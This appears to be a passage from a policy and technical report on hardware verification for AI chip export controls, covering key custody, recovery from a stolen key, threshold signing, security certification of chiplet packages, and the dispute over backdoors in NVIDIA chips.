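Scher and Thiergart expect most of the approaches they studied to need years of research, but they are more optimistic about two. They think developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also think connection limits would need only minor changes to existing technology. O'Gara's paper, which draws on an August 2024 workshop, lists open questions without giving ratings. One question is whether an adjustable cap can withstand even moderately well-funded attackers.

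The disagreement about connection limits is smaller than it looks, because Scher and Thiergart assume that inspectors can enter the data centre and monitor the equipment, an arrangement closer to the outside limits that Ansari also considers near-term. On FlexHEG, they estimate the development time for one simple version, while Ansari rates how far the general design had come by 2026. A design could be two years from working and still have no complete prototype. Ansari also chose the more cautious assessment whenever sources disagreed.

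None of these assessments is fully independent, and none is based on tests of finished hardware. Petrie also co-wrote O'Gara's paper, and Ansari relies on Petrie's designs, as do Scher and Thiergart. Ansari's ratings are one author's reading of the literature.

Little testing has been reported. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but give no results. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG architecture or Petrie's licence-checking blocks, or tested either against physical attacks.

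Petrie and Aarne think deploying FlexHEG parts could take two to four years if they prove easy to add to existing machines. They estimate that hardware built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development. F might therefore be able to put an interlock on an external network card fairly soon, but secure meters inside the compute chiplets would require a new design from A.

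## Deciding who holds the keys and who vouches for each part

A secure meter in A's chiplets would be of little use if the verifier couldn't trust the key that signs its readings. Every identity, manifest and location reply also depends on a public key that the verifier accepts without further proof. Some organisation holds the matching private key, and it is called a certificate authority if it uses that key to certify other parties' keys.

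### Six duties and three ways to assign them

Somebody has to issue certificates, publish reference values, keep a registry of chips, sign firmware, revoke compromised keys (tell verifiers to stop accepting them) and answer for false attestations. The table shows three ways to assign these duties for the invented package. In the common system, the vendors keep their own keys but follow shared rules, and a shared root authority certifies each vendor.

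| Duty | Integrator in charge | Vendors in a common certificate system | Independent or international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue certificates | F certifies every die, using the vendors' lists | A and B certify their dies, and F certifies the package | The body certifies A, B and F, and countersigns each manifest |
| Publish reference values | F | A and B for their firmware, F for the combination | A, B and F, after an approved laboratory's review |
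| Keep the registry | F | Each company keeps its part in a common format | The body |
| Sign firmware | A and B, with F's countersignature | A and B | A and B, with the body's approval |
| Revoke keys | F | A vendor for its dies, the shared root for a vendor | The body |
| Answer for a false attestation | F to the buyer, the vendors to F | Whoever signed the false statement | The signer, and the body if it was careless |

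The first arrangement suits a commercial buyer, who deals with one company and can sue it if necessary. It suits an export official poorly, because an integrator that hid two compute chiplets would also be certifying its own parts list. The common system lets each company vouch for what it knows best, but F still vouches for the package as a whole. Only the third arrangement has an outsider sign the manifest, and that signature would mean little unless the outsider had access to E's factory.

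Little of the third arrangement exists. Avellar and Grunewald note that the United States has no system for accrediting third-party export auditors. BIS's records show cumulative shipments, not what a data centre holds now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but Data Center Validated End Users must keep them and report twice a year. A registry for F's package would also have to record which dies are in it and whether anyone has replaced or scrapped them.

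Legal liability also has gaps. Under US export law, NVIDIA and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens to their chips after a distributor or reseller sells them on, unless they know that it plans to divert them. A seller that sees warning signs must ask questions and can't deliberately avoid the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too, although prosecuting them may require extradition. A failed attestation would probably count as a warning sign, so running a verification server could increase F's legal exposure. These rules concern diversion, so a buyer who loses money because B signed a false certificate would probably have to rely on its contracts with F, and F on its contract with B.

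### When a vendor disappears or comes under pressure

If B goes bankrupt, its chiplets keep working and verifiers can still check their certificates. But B no longer fixes its firmware or revokes keys, and a liquidator might sell the signing keys with its other assets. An integrator in charge could keep vouching for the dies it has recorded. It could repair B's firmware only if its contract provided for escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and a means of signing it, and releases them if B fails. A common system could stop accepting new dies under B's certificate and pass B's duties to another member, if one agreed to pay for them. An independent body could hold the escrow and maintain the registry, but it would have to hire somebody to write the firmware.

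A vendor that merely leaves the market still has its keys and staff. F could pay it for several more years of support, or a common system or independent body could require a minimum support period from every vendor that joins. Once support ends, verifiers would have to decide whether to keep accepting old firmware with known flaws.

The hardest case is a healthy vendor that comes under a rival state's law. The state could order B to sign a false certificate or malicious firmware and forbid it to tell anyone. F could stop accepting new B dies and freeze the firmware at the last version that an outside laboratory had reviewed, but it would then miss later fixes. The other members of a common system could suspend B, though B's government might treat this as a sanction. An international body could require a laboratory in a second country to approve each release. But if rival states ran the body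 jointly and each had a veto, either could block the revocation of its own company's key. They would need to agree in advance on what evidence would automatically suspend a key.

### A stolen key after 50,000 packages

Suppose F has shipped 50,000 packages when B discovers that a thief has copied the private key it uses to sign its chiplets' certificates. B signs firmware with a different key, which is still safe.

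The thief can now create a key pair on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to a genuine B chiplet. Rejecting certificates dated after the theft would not help, because the thief can backdate them. The private keys inside the 50,000 genuine chiplets are still secret, however, because the thief cannot calculate them from B's signing key.

How much of the attestation a verifier can still trust depends on F's manifests, which F signed before the theft. If the manifest for package 17 contains the public key of its input/output chiplet, B1, a verifier can recognise B1 without B's certificate. If the manifest contains only B1's serial number, the thief can certify a false key under that number.

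| Claim | Manifest contains B1's public key | Manifest contains only B1's serial number |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 are genuine and run approved firmware | Survives | Survives |
| B1 is genuine | Survives | Fails |
| The layout, internal timing and memory serial numbers are as B1 reports | Survives as far as it did before | Fails |
| The package is within a certain distance | Survives | Survives only for compute chiplets that sign |
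| The compute chiplets performed a certain number of operations | Survives | Survives if they sign their own counts |
| The package exchanged data only with listed packages | Survives as far as it did before | Fails |

In the second case, an owner could use a false B chiplet to report that A3 and A4 were on their usual links when they were elsewhere. The owner still could not forge A3's signature, but could obtain a real one through a relay.

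B and F could repair the damage in five steps:

1. B revokes the stolen key with a higher-level key, which it should keep offline. If the thief has that one too, nobody can tell B's notices from the thief's, so F, the shared root or the independent body has to announce the revocation.
2. Verifiers reject every certificate that the stolen key signed, except those for public keys in F's 50,000 manifests.
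3. B creates a new signing key and certifies it with the higher-level key.
4. Each B1 signs a fresh nonce with its existing private key. B compares the public key with F's manifest and its own factory records.
5. If they match, B issues a new certificate for the same public key.

No package has to return to the factory, though someone has to visit those without a network connection. If B no longer exists, F can issue the replacement certificates from its manifests, but A cannot because it never had a record of B's keys. If neither B nor F recorded the public keys, no remote check can distinguish the genuine keys from the thief's, and somebody has to examine the packages.

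Microsoft engineers were due to present a related method at the October 2026 summit that CHIPS Alliance describes. The method lets a chip regenerate its certificate chain from internal secrets, with a cryptographically separate identity each time. It would help more if the chiplets' own keys had leaked, but here the old key is useful because it ties B1 to F's manifest.

Step 2 needs the exception for F's manifests. Without it, all 50,000 packages would fail at once, and customers' servers would stop sending work to 200,000 sound compute chiplets. B would then have a strong reason to delay admitting the theft. B could limit the damage beforehand by using a separate signing key for every 5,000 chiplets, so that one stolen key would affect only a tenth of its chiplets.

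If the thief had stolen the firmware key instead, B1 would accept malicious firmware. The verifier should still detect an unfamiliar measurement if B signs its reference values with yet another key. To stop B1 from accepting the malicious firmware, B would need a spare firmware key already registered in the chiplet's fuses and a way to disable the old one.

### Requiring several parties to sign

Threshold signing would make the original theft harder. B, F and an auditor could each hold a share of the certificate key, with any two of them able to sign. A small example shows how:

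1. The private key is 5. The parties choose a straight line that has the value 5 at *x* = 0, such as 5 + 3*x*.
2. B receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 8. F receives 11, the value at *x* = 2, and the auditor 14, the value at *x* = 3.
3. Two points determine a line, so any two parties could recover the key. For B and F, the calculation is 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

Recovering the key would put all of it on one computer, where a thief could copy it. The parties therefore combine partial signatures instead. In one common type of scheme, the main part of a signature is

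*s* = *k* + *c* × *d*

where *d* is the private key, *k* is a secret number for one-time use, and *c* comes from a hash that covers the message. Suppose *k* is 4, which the parties share along the line 4 + 2*x*, and *c* is 3. B computes 6 + 3 × 8 = 30, and F computes 8 + 3 × 11 = 41. Anyone can combine these as 2 × 30 − 41 = 19, which equals 4 + 3 × 5. Real schemes use enormous numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so one share reveals nothing about the key.

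The result is an ordinary signature, so verifiers need no new software. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, the chance that two or more lose theirs is about 0.12%. After a single theft, the holders could replace their shares without changing the public key, so the 50,000 certificates would remain valid. A bankrupt vendor could not stop the others from signing, and a government that controlled only B could not sign.

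But two holders can still conspire, or come under the same government. They can also sign a false manifest in good faith if E has deceived them both. The finished signature doesn't show which two holders took part, so a court would need a log or separate signatures to decide who was responsible. Requiring two rival states to both sign would give each a veto, including over urgent revocations. Threshold signing also doesn't protect the keys inside the chiplets. Scher and Thiergart call the protection of those keys the main security issue for remote location checks.

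### Reviewing the parts

A correct signature from B proves little if B's chiplet is badly designed, so somebody has to evaluate the design. Data-centre companies used to commission their own audits of suppliers' firmware, but according to Microsoft, usually only the company that commissioned an audit got the assurance from it. Microsoft and Google therefore worked with the Open Compute Project on a common programme, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), which began in 2023.

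*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the reviewer's side. The reviewer obtains or writes a threat model, then works through up to three scopes. The first covers flaws that could compromise one component, the second covers the interaction between components, and the third covers physical attacks. The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests again.

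The second scope matters most for a package of chiplets. In one device, the reviewers found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new protected environment, which would have let an attacker use one to exploit the other. A and B could easily create a similar gap if each assumed that the other's chiplet was checking requests.

A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. The short report can list unresolved problems, and only the vendor can decide whether to publish it. A missing report could mean that B never commissioned a review or that it disliked the result. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a sales page by another reviewer, describes the short report as a signed file that identifies the firmware by its hash. The file uses the same manifest format as reference values, so F's verifier could automatically look up a report for the firmware that B1 is running. Each new firmware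 release needs another review.

The programme originally gave designers no list of requirements to meet. A companion framework supplied one in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

More people can check an open design. The security firm NCC Group audited Caliptra, the open root of trust, under S.A.F.E., and published the full report. If A used Caliptra, a government that distrusted A could read both the design and the audit. Neither would show whether A's foundry had made the circuit as published, or whether A had connected it correctly to the rest of the chiplet.

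### Why certified parts do not make a certified package

Common Criteria, an international security certification system, does result in a verdict. Laboratories test a product against stated requirements, often from a protection profile, which sets out the threats and requirements for a type of product. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) describes a renewed profile for a single tamper-resistant security chip, and DSC-iTC's *cPP DSC V2.0* covers dedicated security components. F could use such profiles for a root of trust, but neither describes a package like F's.

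A protection profile for chiplet systems is in preparation. *A Protection Profile for Chiplet Systems* (ICCC, 2026), a conference abstract, divides the threats into supply-chain threats and physical attacks between chiplets. Most comments on the draft profile asked its writers to justify their requirements, so they agreed on five tasks that a chiplet system has to perform securely: provisioning, ownership transfer, debugging, secure start-up and remote attestation. They could then derive the requirements from these tasks. Secure-IC, which offers the profile for download, also sells a root of trust for chiplets, so it has both relevant expertise and an interest in what the profile requires. Neither the abstract nor Secure-IC names a package that has passed an evaluation against the profile.

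The rules for smart cards show what F would have to add. A smart card usually combines a certified chip with another company's software. *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), the Joint Interpretation Library's rules for certification bodies, lets a laboratory reuse the chip's evaluation but still requires separate functional tests and a vulnerability analysis of the combination. The laboratory also has to check that the software follows the chip's security guidance.

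Suppose A's certificate was issued on the assumption that the integrator would disconnect a test port after assembly, and B's on the assumption that only trusted chiplets could use its test network. F connects A's port to B's network and leaves it active. Both certificates are still correct, but an attacker may now have a route from one chiplet into the other. Neither A's laboratory nor B's could have found this, because the connection did not exist when they tested the parts.

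The evidence also expires, because a laboratory can reuse a component's detailed evaluation report for at most 18 months. In a chain of components, the limit runs from the date of the oldest report. If A's report dates from January 2026 and B's from October 2026, F's laboratory has to submit its results by July 2027. A new kind of attack can force an earlier reassessment. The rules also assume that the base component has at least the assurance level sought for the finished product, so one weakly evaluated chiplet could keep the whole package from reaching that level.

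The smart-card rules cover E only partly, through evidence about delivery and acceptance. ICCC's *Secure Packaging of Chiplets* (2026), another conference abstract, proposes extending certification to the factories that assemble and test packages. This matters more for F's package than for a smart card, because E could change the package's contents without altering any certified die.

### The dispute over backdoors and remote shut-off

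A company that signs a chip's firmware can vouch for the chip, but it could also sign an update that disables the chip. Foreign customers therefore worry about control even when a proposal covers only verification.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less advanced accelerator that the United States had just allowed the company to sell to China again. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the agency pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. It asked NVIDIA for an explanation, citing Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

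The suspicion that the H20 contained a hidden shut-off had commercial consequences, although the lawmakers' proposals are not evidence that one existed. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported two weeks later that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the chip, most strongly for government work. Security may not have been the only motive, since China was also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips.

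NVIDIA argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in shut-off would create a single point of failure for hackers to exploit in machines such as medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main historical example was the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' communications. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* adds that an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and that only one commercial phone used it.

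Supporters of location checks reply that they also oppose these functions, and the Chip Security Act would not require a shut-off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a timed ping, unlike Clipper, cannot read the customer's data or affect the chip's work, and that the owner would know about the software. CNAS contrasts Clipper with the iPhone's security module, which enforces rules about software while protecting the user's data.

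The Clipper comparison is a weak objection to a signed ping but a stronger one to licences that expire, which, unlike a ping, give their issuer control over the chip. Supporters reply by quoting NVIDIA's statement that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but a check that the law requires is not optional in the same sense.

NVIDIA has since moved closer to them. It now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. A Reuters article in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift. None of this requires a remote shut-off, so it does not contradict NVIDIA's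 main argument from 2025.

Even without a shut-off circuit in F's package, A and B could each misuse their power to sign firmware. A verifier can also pressure an owner without touching the chip, by accepting only the newest firmware or revoking a certificate. Owners would be better protected if they could refuse an update, inspect a public log of releases and appeal a revocation. A failed check could lead to an inspection instead of an automatic penalty.

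### Secrecy, privacy and the vendors' interests

Certification already has a way to protect trade secrets. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's rules, the detailed report on a component's weaknesses goes to the laboratory and certification body that evaluate the finished product, but not to the product's integrator. F could therefore have its package certified without seeing A's confidential results. F would receive A's user guidance and the certification report, and would have to trust the laboratory about the rest.

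A registry is more sensitive because it could reveal how many packages each customer owns and where they are. Publishing hashes of serial numbers would not hide much, since anyone could hash every likely number and compare the results. To prevent this, F could add a secret random value to each number before hashing it and give that value only to authorised verifiers.

Revocation checks can leak information as well. If a verifier asked B's server about B1 every time the package started, B would learn when the owner was using it. The verifier can avoid this by downloading the whole list of revoked chiplets. Even if all 50,000 chiplets were on the list, at 32 bytes each, it would be only 1.6 megabytes. However, a verifier with an old copy could miss a recent revocation.

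The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits routine government access, but a customer might still object to its supplier holding the data, and the supplier's government could demand it.

Vendors need a reason to take on this work. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA called the known diversion of controlled US products insignificant. A company with that view has little reason to spend money on prevention unless customers or the law require it. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise to exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions.

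Such an exemption for F's package would benefit F but not its suppliers, unless their contracts shared the gain. F would gain the larger market, while A and B would pay for the new circuits and C might have to redesign its memory stacks. B would also risk liability for a package worth far more than its own chiplet. F would probably have to pay its suppliers more, cap B's liability, and refuse to buy dies whose makers will not record keys and support revocation.
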